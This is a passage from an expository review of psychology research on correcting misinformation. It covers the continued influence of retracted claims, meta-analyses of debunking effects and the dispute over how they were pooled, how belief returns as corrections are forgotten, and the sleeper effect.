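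How much people use a claim clearly depends on its role in the story. In the first experiment of the 1993 paper, Johnson and Seifert gave some of their 61 students a version in which the manager of a shop across the street calls the fire brigade, and the shop sells the same materials, oil paint and gas cylinders. Afterwards, 80% of these students could say what the shop sold, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers that blamed paint and gas for the fire. Students who had read that the materials were in the closet, and then that they weren't, gave 3.40, close to the 3.88 of students who never read a retraction. Remembering the materials was therefore not enough to make students blame them as often, unless the story had also placed them where they could have started the fire.

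This fits the mental-model account and can be reconciled with the online finding that a denial alone is enough, although the two seem at first to conflict. A sentence about a closet "reportedly containing" paint leads readers to place paint, at least briefly, in the closet, where it would matter, whereas mentioning the shop never puts paint there. For a claim to influence them, people may therefore need to see how it would explain the event but not to accept it, much as people told in advance that feedback was false were still affected by it.

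The second experiment tested whether students would stop using the paint to explain the fire if they were given another cause. Some of the 81 students read the retraction with no alternative cause. Others also read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances, which pointed to arson.

| Average number of | Claim never corrected | Bare retraction | Retraction and arson | Arson, paint never mentioned |
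|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fitted paint and gas | 4.32 | 4.14 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| Answers that fitted arson | 1.47 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Direct mentions of paint or gas | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 0.29 |

The bare retraction barely changed the count here, whereas a similar one halved it in the experiment by Bush and colleagues. With about twenty students in a group, chance could easily produce a difference that large. The arson evidence had a much larger effect. Students who read it explained the fire nearly as if they had never heard of the paint, even though they were less likely to recall the correction than those who got the bare retraction (75% against 95%). This is compatible with a retrieval account, because arson may simply come to mind first, but it is a reason not to assume that remembering the retraction is what protects people.

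The bottom row is less encouraging, because students who had an alternative still mentioned the paint or gas about as often as everyone else who had read about it. Some of these mentions come from their summaries and may only record what the reports contained. Still, the students kept the paint in their account of events, though they had mostly stopped using it to explain things.

Eye movements show more directly how people process a correction as they read it. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 74 students reading pairs of short news articles about 12 events. In one pair, for example, the first article said a bushfire was lit deliberately. The second article did not contradict this, attributed the fire to lightning without mentioning the earlier claim, or repeated the earlier claim, ruled it out and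 then attributed the fire to lightning. Afterwards the students rated statements that depended on the original cause, such as one about whether the government should spend more on preventing arson.

On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the original cause averaged 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 when the article gave only the new cause, and 0.49 when it also repeated the original one. The students spent longer on articles that contained a correction, even after allowing for length, and less time on the unrelated details before and after it. They evidently noticed the correction and put some effort into reading it. But they may have been unusually alert, because they answered questions after every four stories and would soon have learned what to look for.

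The study also tested whether people with more working memory, the capacity to hold and handle information in mind, were better at no longer relying on the original cause. If people keep relying on it because they can't fit the claim and the correction together, those with more working memory should rely on it less. They didn't, and Wong and colleagues count this as evidence against the account in which the correction never enters the mental model.

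That evidence is weak because the memory tests had low reliability (0.31 and 0.35, where 1 would be perfect) and could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Two of the study's other results suggest the opposite. Stronger readers, who should be better at building a coherent picture from a text, reduced their reliance on the original cause more after a correction. Repeating the old claim next to the new one also helped, as one would expect if people need to see the conflict to revise the story. This result is also evidence against the idea that claims persist because they are familiar, since repetition should then have made them more persistent.

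Wong and colleagues did not test a group that never read the original cause, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.49 reflects continued influence.

None of these experiments can easily distinguish someone who briefly forgets the retraction from someone who remembers it and uses the claim anyway. *To be continued*, a preprint with six experiments and 1,446 participants, reports that people often relied on a claim they recognised as misleading, and that those who knowingly used the claim relied on it more overall. When asked why, they said it seemed relevant or explained things. The pattern held when the experimenters warned people beforehand or changed how credible the source was.

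This is the best evidence so far that memory failure doesn't fully explain continued reliance on retracted claims. It is not decisive, because people are often poor judges of why they gave an answer, and "it was relevant" is a natural reply when someone points out that you used a discredited fact. Recognising a claim as misleading when asked also doesn't prove that you had the retraction in mind a few minutes earlier. But after a debriefing, reliance fell most among the people who had already identified the claim as misleading, which is hard to explain by forgetting alone. They seem to have known that the claim was doubtful but treated it as acceptable to use in the task until the debriefing.

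The task may encourage people to use the retracted claim. Participants who have just read about explosions and toxic fumes have to write down what could have caused them, and the only possible cause in the story is the one Lucas withdrew. Bush and colleagues suggest that people also carry over an expectation from ordinary conversation, that speakers have good reasons for bringing something up. When a report mentions paint and then takes it back, readers may therefore assume that the paint mattered somehow.

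They tested this with the corrections in the table above. In the stronger denial, Lucas ruled out paint anywhere on the premises, so it could not have been in another room. This did no better than the plain denial and perhaps worse (the difference was not quite significant). Corrections that explained how the mistake arose, through a misread closet or a cancelled delivery, did significantly better than the two denials taken together. Most of that advantage came from the stronger denial's poor result. Compared with the plain denial alone, the explanations lowered the count by only 0.3 to 0.4 of an answer.

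The evidence best fits a mixture of usefulness and forgetting. In the Michigan experiments, nearly everyone could report the retraction, and their answers depended on whether something else could explain the fire. It is more plausible that they used the claim about the paint because it was useful than that they kept forgetting a one-sentence retraction. Online, where many people couldn't or didn't report the retraction, ordinary forgetting and inattention probably play a larger part.

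### Whether attitudes follow the same pattern

An account of a warehouse fire needs a cause, but an opinion of a person does not depend on any single fact in the same way. If retracted claims persist because a story makes less sense without them, people should find it easier to discard a retracted accusation against a person than a retracted claim about paint in the warehouse.

Thorson's experiments on belief echoes seem to suggest the opposite. In one design, participants read that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon, and then that this was untrue. They still rated the candidate lower than did people who had never read the accusation. But Mickelberg and colleagues point out in *Did he or didn't he?* that this happened only when the candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed. Participants may already have distrusted the other party's politicians,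 and the accusation would have made that suspicion more specific.

Thorson also concluded that belief echoes can arise either automatically or through deliberate thought. An automatic echo might be just a bad feeling about a name. In a deliberate one, a person might reason that a politician who attracts such accusations has probably done something to deserve them. That person remembers the correction accurately, so repeating it would not address their reasoning.

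The pattern is harder to see in real campaigns. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments conducted during the last two months of the 2020 US election by a team that included Thorson. Fact-checks reliably made people's beliefs more accurate but had minuscule effects on their attitudes. A belief echo could explain this result, since the correction would change the belief but leave the attitude unmoved. The result would also look the same if voters had made up their minds about the candidates long before, and neither a false claim nor its correction could shift them much.

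Mickelberg and colleagues avoided politics by using a stranger, John from the 27 statements. In each of three experiments, about 300 participants rated his likeability on a seven-point scale. They also answered questions that the accusation would help to answer, which gave a score from 0 to 7. The table shows how far each group's results differed from those of people who read no accusation.

| Accusation against John | Likeability, not retracted | Likeability, retracted | Reliance on the claim, not retracted | Reliance on the claim, retracted |
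|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 | 3.69 | 0.23 |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 | 4.22 | 0.49 |
| Cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree | −0.69 | 0.08 | 3.74 | 0.02 |

Only the claim about the dog produced statistically significant continued influence, and it did so on both measures. For both the dog and the affair, about a fifth of the drop in likeability remained after the retraction. The dog claim had lowered likeability twice as much initially, so its remaining effect was large enough to detect. The result is therefore not evidence that cruelty to animals is harder to discount than an affair. For the tree claim, none of the drop remained.

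Mickelberg and colleagues had tried to give John's story a gap like the one in the warehouse fire story. Participants also read that John and his wife had seen a marriage therapist, that he had taken his dog to the vet with a head injury, or that he now had a clear view of the river because the neighbours' tree was gone. Each fact remained after the retraction and needed another explanation. If gaps drive continued influence, the tree should have been the strongest case, because people in a pilot test thought it fitted the accusation best. But after the retraction, participants hardly blamed John for the missing tree.

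The prominence of the retraction may matter more. The retractions about John began with the word "RETRACTION" in capitals, followed by a sentence saying that he did NOT do it, while the retraction in the warehouse story is one of many police messages. Connor Desai and Reimers mention unpublished work of their own in which just labelling the warehouse message as a correction made people much more likely to report it. Nobody seems to have compared stories about fires with stories about people using equally prominent retractions, so it is too early to say that impressions of people are easier to correct.

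The experiments on John don't rule out a lasting effect of retracted accusations either. When Mickelberg and colleagues pooled the three experiments, the estimate for likeability was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.09. That range includes zero, but it also includes an effect larger than the one the retracted story about the dog produced. Adding their earlier experiments, in which people rated John repeatedly as they read, shrank the estimate to −0.07 but didn't settle whether there is an effect. If the true effect is about that size, experiments with a hundred people per group will usually miss it and occasionally detect it, which roughly matches the findings so far in research on impressions of people.

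## How much corrections achieve on average

The Michigan experiments had only about twenty students per group, too few to establish how much a retraction alone achieves. A meta-analysis can give a more reliable estimate, but researchers must first put likeability ratings, shares of sixty points and counts of answers on a common scale. They usually use *d*, the gap between groups relative to the spread of scores.

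Suppose ratings of the restaurant story typically differ from their group's average by about 2.5 points. If a correction lowers the average by one point, *d* is 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of the people who didn't get the correction believe the story more than the average person who did. At a *d* of 1 the figure is 84%, and at 2 it is 98%.

The 2017 meta-analysis *Debunking*, by Chan, Albarracin and two colleagues, pooled 52 samples totaling 6,878 people. The samples came from only eight research reports, all about false news accounts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*. These accounts included the warehouse fire, the "death panels" in the 2010 US health care law and a candidate's supposed donations from a felon.

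Uncorrected claims had a very large effect (*d* = 2.41 to 3.08). The correction effect was 1.14 to 1.33, and the persistence effect was 0.75 to 1.06. In a single experiment, the correction and persistence effects would add up to the effect of the uncorrected claim. Here their sum is smaller, probably because the comparisons came from different experiments. The share of the claim's effect that corrections removed is therefore uncertain, somewhere between 40% and 60%.

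The same results look much worse when expressed as odds. Chan and Albarracin quote a 2025 handbook chapter in which Albarracin and Zhou put the odds of success at 272 to 1 for a false claim and 8 to 1 for a correction, and conclude that introducing a new belief is 34 times more effective than correcting an old one. These odds appear to be converted from the highest figure for claims and the lowest for corrections. Converting the lowest figure for claims and the highest for corrections would give a ratio of about 7. Measured in *d*, the claims' effect was about two or three times as large as the corrections'.

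In the 2017 analysis, more detailed corrections were associated with larger correction effects but also with larger persistence effects, which surprised the authors. One possible reason is that researchers write longer corrections for more convincing claims. When a claim raises belief more, a correction can remove more of that belief and still leave more behind. Persistence was also stronger when people had thought of reasons supporting the claim, as the firefighter experiments would suggest.

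### Smaller estimates from other analyses

Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found far less persistence. False claims still had a small effect after correction, with a correlation (*r*) of −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. This is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1 and was barely statistically significant (p = .045). The 2017 estimate is at least seven times larger. The two analyses covered different sets of studies, and the size of the gap suggests that the choice of studies matters a lot.

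Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, suited the audience's worldview, or came from the source of the original claim. The coherence result fits the finding that students stopped blaming the paint once they could blame arson. Corrections worked less well when the claim came from a credible source or when people had already come across it several times.

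Corrections were also less effective when the gap between claim and correction was longer, although Johnson and Seifert found no loss of effectiveness when they moved the retraction from Message 6 to Message 12. Their gap was a few pages of reading, and a longer one might matter more. All these patterns come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies one thing at a time.

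The kind of claim also makes a large difference. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found an average correlation of 0.35 between corrections and reduced belief. It was 0.48 for claims researchers had invented and 0.14 for claims already in circulation. People have little reason to defend a claim they have just read in a fictional story, whereas they may have had years to gather reasons for believing a real rumour. The larger averages therefore probably overstate how much a correction will reduce a belief that someone held before the experiment.

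### The null result for science

In 2023, Chan and Albarracin published a second meta-analysis, this time on correcting false claims about scientific subjects such as vaccines and climate change. It covered 74 experiments and about 60,000 people, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research Identifies Factors That Make Correcting Misinformation About Science More Successful*. They concluded that the attempted corrections were "on average, not successful". Giving Compass, a website for charitable donors, ran a blunter quotation about the study: "People believe in the misinformation as much before as after the debunk."

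Publications give two different figures for this null result because Chan and Albarracin corrected their data. The original article reported a *d* of 0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.43), based on 205 effect sizes. According to Simmons, they then found mistakes in how they had coded the effect sizes. Chan and Albarracin confirm that they recalculated the effect sizes and submitted a correction. The corrected *d* is 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26), based on 245 effect sizes. The preprint by Butler and colleagues quotes the first figure, and their published article quotes the second. Neither figure is significantly different from zero, so the conclusion stayed the same.

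Butler and colleagues objected in October 2025 in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the meta-analysis. They attributed the null result to the "inappropriate pooling" of correction effects with sign-reversed persistence effects.

Suppose ten research teams test Colin's correction of the restaurant story, and all get the same results. Belief averages 6 among people who heard the story uncorrected, 4 among those who also heard the correction, and 2 among those who heard neither. The correction effect and the persistence effect are both 2 points, but the persistence effect enters the pool as −2. Each team can include only one comparison group.

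| Comparison group the teams chose | Effects in the pool | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|
| All ten chose people who heard the story uncorrected | Ten of +2 | +2 |
| Five chose each group | Five of +2, five of −2 | 0 |
| All ten chose people who never heard the story | Ten of −2 | −2 |

Colin's correction works equally well in every row, and only the teams' choice of comparison group changes. Simmons similarly points out that the pooled figure in the real data is slightly positive largely because the dataset has more correction effects than persistence effects. If there were equal numbers of each, his separate estimates would give a pooled figure of about 0.045.

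Each effect is clear on its own. Chan and Albarracin put the correction effect at 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50) and the persistence effect at 0.34 (0.12 to 0.55). The quotation in Giving Compass is therefore wrong. About 65% of uncorrected people believed the claim more strongly than the average corrected person did.

### Why Chan and Albarracin pooled the effects

Chan and Albarracin say they pooled the two effects deliberately. Their preregistered aim was to find out what makes corrections succeed or fail, and the average was secondary. Most of the experiments gave only one of the two effects, so a measure that needed both, such as their ratio, would have excluded most of the data. They also reject the word "average" because they combined the effects with an established multivariate method. The choice of method makes no practical difference here, since Simmons found that a simple average of all the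 effects gives 0.114 and the multivariate method gives 0.110.

The shortage of complete experiments is a real difficulty, but they didn't have to reverse any signs because of it. They mention network meta-analysis as an alternative, which can combine experiments that compare different pairs of groups and still estimate each difference separately. It assumes that the experiments are otherwise similar enough to combine, but the method they used also requires a good deal of similarity.

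Pooling may even undermine Chan and Albarracin's main aim. They note that social psychologists tend to measure persistence, while cognitive psychologists tend to measure correction. If social psychologists also tend to study more divisive subjects, corrections on those subjects will get lower pooled scores even if they work just as well. They did find that corrections were less successful on politically polarised subjects. That finding is plausible for other reasons, but it would be more convincing if it held for persistence and correction separately.

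Their best argument concerns publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish some results and not others. A standard check is a funnel plot, which plots each study's effect against its standard error, a measure of imprecision. Small studies are imprecise, so their effects should scatter widely on both sides of the average, while those of large studies should cluster near it. If one side has noticeably fewer studies, unwelcome results may be missing.

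For science claims, the plot of correction effects had too few results on the left, where ineffective corrections would be, and the plot of reversed persistence effects had too few on the right, where claims that left little trace would be. Chan and Albarracin suggest that correction researchers don't publish failed corrections, and that persistence researchers don't publish experiments in which little persisted. Combining the two sets made the plot more symmetrical, which they take as a sign that the pooled measure is more valid.

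The lopsided plots are a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high, but combining them doesn't fix either estimate. Suppose the true correction and persistence effects are both 0.3, and selective publication inflates both to 0.5. The two effects cancel to zero when pooled, with or without the inflation, and the combined plot may look perfectly balanced, but the estimate of what corrections achieve is still too high. Lopsided plots can also have causes other than selective publication, for example if small laboratory studies use more convincing claims than large surveys do.

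Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, independently reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same null result. But the effect became significant under other meta-analytic methods, so the null looks less secure. They also saw fewer signs of publication bias than the original analysis had suggested.

### Whether science is harder to correct

Chan and Albarracin also reported in 2023 that corrections had less effect in science than in any other area, but the evidence for this comes partly from a change in terminology. "Debunking effect" meant the correction effect in the 2017 analysis but the pooled figure in 2023. Chan and Albarracin's reply quotes a 2025 article, co-authored by Albarracin, that compares the 2017 figure of 1.14 to 1.33 with the 2023 figure of 0.19, even though they measure different things, and suggests that corrections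 may work differently in different domains.

A fairer comparison keeps the two effects apart. The figures marked "about" are conversions from correlations.

| Meta-analysis | Claims | Correction effect (*d*) | Persistence effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debunking* | News accounts | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | Continued influence studies | – | about 0.10 |
| Walter and Murphy | Health | about 0.56 | – |
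| Walter and Murphy | Marketing | about 0.37 | – |
| Walter and Murphy | Politics | about 0.30 | – |
| Chan and Albarracin | Science, corrected data | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Corrections of science claims had much smaller effects than corrections of the news accounts in the 2017 analysis, but about the same effects as corrections in marketing and politics in Walter and Murphy's. Some of the gap with 2017 may also arise because the science claims had changed beliefs less to begin with. If we add the correction and persistence effects for science together, we get a rough estimate of the claims' original effect on belief, and corrections removed slightly over half of it, much as in 2017. Albarracin and Zhou put the odds of success for false science claims at 7 to 1, which converts to a *d* of about 1.1. If the original effect was that large, corrections removed little more than a third of it.

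The two sides also disagree about whether the 2023 article misled people. Butler and colleagues found that 18 of the 52 papers citing it used it to claim that correcting science misinformation doesn't work. Chan and Albarracin went through the same 52 and accepted only six. They rejected nine of the other twelve because those papers referred to the debunking effect rather than the correction effect. One of the nine says that "debunking false information is also rarely effective at best". Few readers of that sentence would guess that "debunking" has a technical meaning under which a correction can halve a false belief and still score zero, so the higher count seems closer to the truth.

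Butler and colleagues have shown that the null result is not evidence that corrections fail, and Chan and Albarracin now say it should not be read that way. Chan and Albarracin are right that the correction effect alone gives too optimistic a picture, because much of the false belief remains and a modest reduction may not change anyone's behavior. The two groups disagree little about the facts. Two weeks after the exchange, Albarracin and Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, both put their names to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, which concludes that debunking reduces misperceptions but does not eliminate them.

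Simmons warns against citing any of these averages, including his own separate estimates of 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence, because the underlying studies differ so much and some of the effect sizes may be invalid. Walter and Murphy's results partly support him, since their average of 0.35 describes neither the constructed claims nor the real ones. Still, every analysis found some benefit from corrections or some remaining influence of the claim, and those that reported the two effects separately found both. The average size of either effect is a poor guide to what a particular correction will do.

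The averages are also a poor guide to what people will believe a month later. Chan and Albarracin's reply does not report how many of the pooled experiments tested people after a delay, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe immediate testing as the norm. *You don’t have to tell a story!* reports an experiment with a delayed test, in which the correction had a smaller effect after the delay and people remembered less of what they had read.

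## Forgetting that a claim was corrected

Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested 612 people in the United States before a set of corrections, just after it and a month later. They also asked those who had read the corrections what they remembered being told.

### Belief after a month

Participants rated 32 statements from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Sixteen were true and sixteen were false, such as the claim that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. Then 410 participants read a short refutation of each false statement and a confirmation of each true one. The refutation about vaccines repeated the claim and called it false, explained that the body quickly excretes the kind of mercury in vaccines, and cited an expert panel of the World Health Organization. It also showed participants their own earlier rating to encourage co-activation, which means having the old belief and the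 correction in mind together. The other 202 participants read no corrections but rated the statements again at the same times as the first group.

The 410 participants then rated their belief in each statement again. They used a separate scale, also from "definitely false" to "definitely true", to indicate what the researchers had told them about each one. They repeated both ratings a month later.

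Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured how much of a correction's effect had worn off with a regression index:

b = (d − i) / (p − i)

Here *p* is belief before the correction, *i* is belief immediately after it, and *d* is belief after the delay. Suppose Ruth rates the inspectors story at 6 before Colin corrects it, 2 just afterwards and 4 a month later. Her index is (4 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 0.5, because half of the original drop in her belief has reversed. An index of 0 means the correction has held completely, and an index of 1 means belief has returned to its original level.

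About 78% of participants had an index between 0 and 1. Another 12% were below 0, so they believed the false statements even less after a month than just after the corrections. The remaining 10% believed them more than before the corrections, although ratings drift a little even without corrections.

The index measures the rebound as a proportion of the initial drop in belief, so it can be misleading when a correction has hardly changed someone's belief. A person whose rating goes from 5 to 4 and back to 5 scores 1 for a one-point rebound. Someone whose rating goes from 9 to 1 and then up to 5 scores only 0.5, although the rebound is four times as large.

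If a rating of 6 or more counts as belief, participants believed 11.72% of the false statements just after the corrections and 27.42% a month later.

Belief in the false statements more than doubled within a month, but most corrections still held. Out of every 100 false statements, participants believed about 12 just after the corrections and about 27 a month later. If they still believed all of the original 12, then about 16 of the 27 came from the 88 they had not believed, which is 18% of the 88. If they no longer believed any of the 12, then all 27 came from the 88, which is 31%. So participants came to believe between 18% and 31% of the statements they had not believed just after the corrections, and still did not believe the other 69% to 82%.

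That figure somewhat overstates how well the corrections worked. The 88 include statements that participants doubted from the start, as well as statements they rated at exactly 5, meaning unsure. Participants also had to rate how surprising they found each correction, to make sure they read it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues think this may have led them to underestimate forgetting, since people probably pay less attention to corrections outside the study. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) also reports that successful fact-checks often have only a temporary effect.

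### Forgetting and dissent

Some people who still believed a false statement remembered the correction but disagreed with it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues use "forgetting" for cases in which people believe the statement and wrongly remember the researchers telling them it was true. The table shows both kinds of case as percentages of all the false statements. The middle row is the total minus these two percentages.

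| What participants remembered about a statement they believed | Just after | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers said it was false (dissenting) | 7.01% | 6.19% |
| Unsure what the researchers said | 0.58% | 5.64% |
| The researchers said it was true (forgetting) | 4.13% | 15.59% |
| All statements believed | 11.72% | 27.42% |

Belief rose by 15.7 percentage points over the month. Forgetting accounts for 11.5 points of the rise and uncertainty for 5.1. Dissent fell slightly, but not significantly. Most of the people who forgot had initially known the right answer. Among participants who thought a statement was true after a month, 78% had correctly labelled it false in the first test.

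The apparent problem with the corrections therefore depends on when people are tested. Dissenters accounted for 60% of the remaining belief just after the corrections, which suggests that the corrections needed to be more convincing. A month later, dissenters accounted for 23%, and the corrections mainly needed to be more memorable.

The results also weigh against another possible explanation. People who have just read that a statement is false know which answer the researchers expect, so some may give it without being convinced, then feel freer a month later to say what they think. If that were all that had happened, they would still remember the correction, and more people should have said by then that they disagreed with it.

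Some people may have changed their minds even though the rate of dissent stayed roughly level. Some of the original dissenters presumably forgot the correction during the month, as other participants did, and so were counted in another row of the table. If so, others must have replaced them, perhaps people who had accepted the correction and still remembered it but no longer found it convincing. We can't tell from the totals how many people did this. Dissent would probably also have been more common if the corrections had lacked explanations and reputable sources.

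### How much of the return is due to memory

Participants who remembered the corrections less well after a month also tended to have higher regression indices (a correlation of 0.58). The square of that correlation, 34%, is the share of the variation in regression indices that memory can account for. Swire-Thompson and colleagues report 66% because they adjust for measurement error.

An unreliable measure can't correlate perfectly with anything, even with its only cause. The memory measure had a reliability of 0.85 and the regression index had a reliability of 0.61, so the highest correlation one could expect between them is the square root of 0.85 × 0.61, or 0.72. The observed correlation of 0.58 is 81% of that maximum, and 0.81 squared is 0.66.

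This adjustment is standard, but it assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Participants rated their memory and their belief in the same session, about the same statements and on nearly identical scales. Those who tended to choose high numbers that day would have scored higher on both measures, which would inflate the correlation. The 66% could therefore be too high even as a description of how closely memory and regression are related.

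It is also uncertain whether forgetting a correction causes the belief to return or the other way round. People may infer what they were told from what they now believe. Suppose Ruth keeps noticing that the restaurant is half empty, and gradually decides that there must have been some truth in the hygiene story. If someone then asks what Colin said about it, and she only dimly remembers, she may assume that he confirmed the story. Researchers would count her answer as forgetting, although she had changed her mind because of the empty tables.

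Belief and memory correlated at 0.51 just after the corrections and at 0.82 a month later. Swire-Thompson and colleagues attribute the increase to the first memory test, on which nearly everyone did so well that scores varied too little to correlate strongly with belief. But the correlation would also rise if people increasingly used their beliefs to fill gaps in their memory.

Half the participants answered the memory questions before the belief questions and half did the reverse, and the order made no difference. This suggests that answering one set did not influence answers to the other. But people can consult their beliefs without first being asked about them.

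Any participants who guessed must have forgotten something, because nobody needs to guess about a correction they remember clearly. Many people probably forgot the corrections within a month. It is less clear how much of the returning belief this forgetting caused, and 66% is not an estimate of that.

Wahlheim and colleagues found a similar association with false headlines. When people were very confident that they recognised a headline as one that had been corrected, their beliefs tended to stay more accurate. Less confident recognition went with smaller improvements and sometimes with less accurate beliefs. This association helps predict who will keep a correction, but like the earlier one, it doesn't show that remembering the correction is what keeps beliefs accurate.

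A better test is to improve some people's memory of a correction and then check whether their beliefs change too. Spearing, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Active Engagement with Graphs Improves the Long-Term Efficacy of Fact-Checks*, which reports two experiments with 471 people. Adding a graph to a fact-check made the fact-check more memorable but did not consistently help people tell accurate headlines from misleading ones. Adding a graph with a multiple-choice question did help, both immediately and after four weeks, but it did not reduce belief regression. People seem to have started out more accurate and then regressed at much the same rate.

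If poor memory were the main cause of regression, better memory should have slowed it. The graphs may not have improved memory enough for this to show. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that making a correction easier to remember is enough to make its effect last.

### Why the claim outlasts the label

Participants in the one-month study often remembered the opposite of what they had read. A common explanation is that people retrieve a claim and its correction through different kinds of memory, familiarity and recollection. Familiarity is a quick sense of having come across something before, without any details. Recollection is slower and brings back the circumstances, such as who made the claim and whether it was true.

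In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, Swire (now Swire-Thompson), Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) explain the theory that people store a corrected claim with something like a "not true" label, which they need recollection to retrieve. Recollection fades with time, while familiarity stays relatively constant. After a month, the idea that inspectors closed the restaurant still sounds familiar to Ruth, and people tend to judge a statement truer because they have met it before (the illusory truth effect). Colin may even have made the idea more familiar, because he had to mention the inspectors to deny the story.

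The theory predicts that people are more likely to stay accurate about confirmed facts than about corrected myths. Someone who forgets whether a claim was confirmed or corrected will still find it familiar, and familiarity makes it seem true, which is right for a fact but wrong for a myth.

Swire and colleagues tested this with 93 students, who rated 20 myths and 20 facts and then learned which were which. They rated the claims again either immediately, after half an hour or after a week. Belief in the facts held steady over the week, while belief in the myths partly returned. The pattern at one week was the same in a second experiment, with 109 people aged 50 to 87. Between one and three weeks, belief in the facts fell about as much as belief in the myths rose.

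The three-week result fits the theory less well, because a lasting sense of familiarity should have continued to support belief in the facts. The difference at one week may also be partly due to the students' initial ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, they initially rated their belief in the myths at 6.03 on average and their belief in the facts at 5.69. A completely successful correction therefore had to lower belief by about six points, while a completely successful confirmation had to raise it by only a little over four, so there was more change to reverse after a correction.

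In the one-month study, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that across all 32 statements, beliefs about the false ones regressed more than beliefs about the true ones. Most of the difference disappeared when they compared eight false and eight true statements that had started about equally far from the right answer. The average index was 0.49 for the false statements and 0.37 for the true ones, which is not a significant difference, though another analysis did find a very small one. People seem to forget confirmations almost as readily as corrections, so much of the regression may be ordinary forgetting, and the familiarity of a false claim may add only a little.

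Familiarity may fade too. *The Trajectory of Truth* notes that familiarity-based explanations of the illusory truth effect predict that it weakens over time, because recent encounters feel more familiar, while an explanation based on forgetting where a statement came from predicts that it strengthens. Even if familiarity fades, it could explain why belief in a corrected claim returns, but only if it fades more slowly than the memory of the correction.

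Recordings of electrical activity in the brain have not settled the matter. *Electrophysiological correlates of the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2020), an exploratory study, suggests that people rely on retracted claims because they recollect them particularly strongly and have not properly integrated the retraction. On this account, Ruth would clearly remember hearing about the inspectors, rather than just finding the story familiar. But the recordings did not differ between the false claims that people accepted and those they rejected, which is the most informative comparison. Other recordings suggest that people process retracted claims more fluently than confirmed ones, which is closer to the familiarity account.

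### Older people

Recollection declines with age, while familiarity changes much less. If the theory is right, older people should find it harder to keep corrections.

Swire and colleagues found this in their second experiment, but only among people aged 65 and over. They were worse at sustaining their disbelief in myths than people aged 50 to 64, who did about as well as the students. The older group accepted the corrections, and their belief in the myths fell substantially at first but then returned relatively steeply. After one to three weeks, detailed corrections had lasted better than brief ones, but only among people under 65.

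These comparisons used small groups of about 14 people, because the 109 participants were split across four retention intervals and two age groups. The result for detailed corrections was only just significant (p = .049).

An earlier experiment, published by Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues in 2005, is weaker evidence than it appears. Older adults were especially likely to mistake claims labelled false for facts three days after repeated corrections. But Swire and colleagues point out that all the health claims were actually true, and that the experimenters had arbitrarily labelled some false. Participants may have had good reason to distrust the labels.

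The one-month study found almost no correlation between age and regression (0.02), but only four of its participants were over 65, so it provides little evidence about the ages at which Swire and colleagues saw a decline.

*The Influence of Age on the Effectiveness of Misinformation Retractions* (2026) examined a wider age range, though it measured continued influence, not the return of belief over weeks. Among 259 online participants aged 21 to 79, age had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for how well people had taken in the material. Among 143 in-person participants aged 56 to 92, retractions became less effective at advanced ages. The online result suggests that some apparent age differences arise while people are reading, before they can forget anything.

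Even people with marked memory problems can make lasting corrections. Di Crosta, La Malva and Palumbo (2026) report in *Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment Can Correct COVID-19 Health-Related Misconceptions* that a simple learning method produced persistent gains in knowledge in this group.

### The sleeper effect

The psychologists Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield found a similar pattern in the 1940s when they studied the US Army's *Why We Fight* films. Some of the films' influence on opinion grew with time. Researchers later used the term "sleeper effect" for a more specific pattern, in which people discount a message at first, perhaps because they distrust its source, and later become more persuaded by it. The original explanation was that people forget the source of a message sooner than its content.

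The sleeper effect proved very hard to reproduce. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) explains that many experiments had found only a "relative" sleeper effect. A message from a trusted source lost influence over time while one from a distrusted source stayed about as persuasive as before, so the gap between them shrank without anyone becoming more persuaded. In 1974, Gillig and Greenwald tested 656 people for a real increase in persuasion and found none in seven attempts.

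Pratkanis and colleagues ran 26 tests of the effect in 16 computer-based experiments, and only five tests were significant. In four of those, the discrediting information came after the message. The average effect across all tests with this order was tiny (*d* = 0.065), and there was none with the opposite order.

Their seventeenth experiment produced a larger effect and is more relevant here because a correction discredited the message. Students read a long magazine article arguing against the four-day working week. Some then read an editor's note saying that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false and the opposite to be true. Straight afterwards, their opinions were close to those of students who had not read the article. Six weeks later, in a seemingly unrelated telephone survey, their opinions had moved significantly towards the article's position. This shift did not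 occur when the note came before the article. Only 8.4% of students correctly recalled what the note said.

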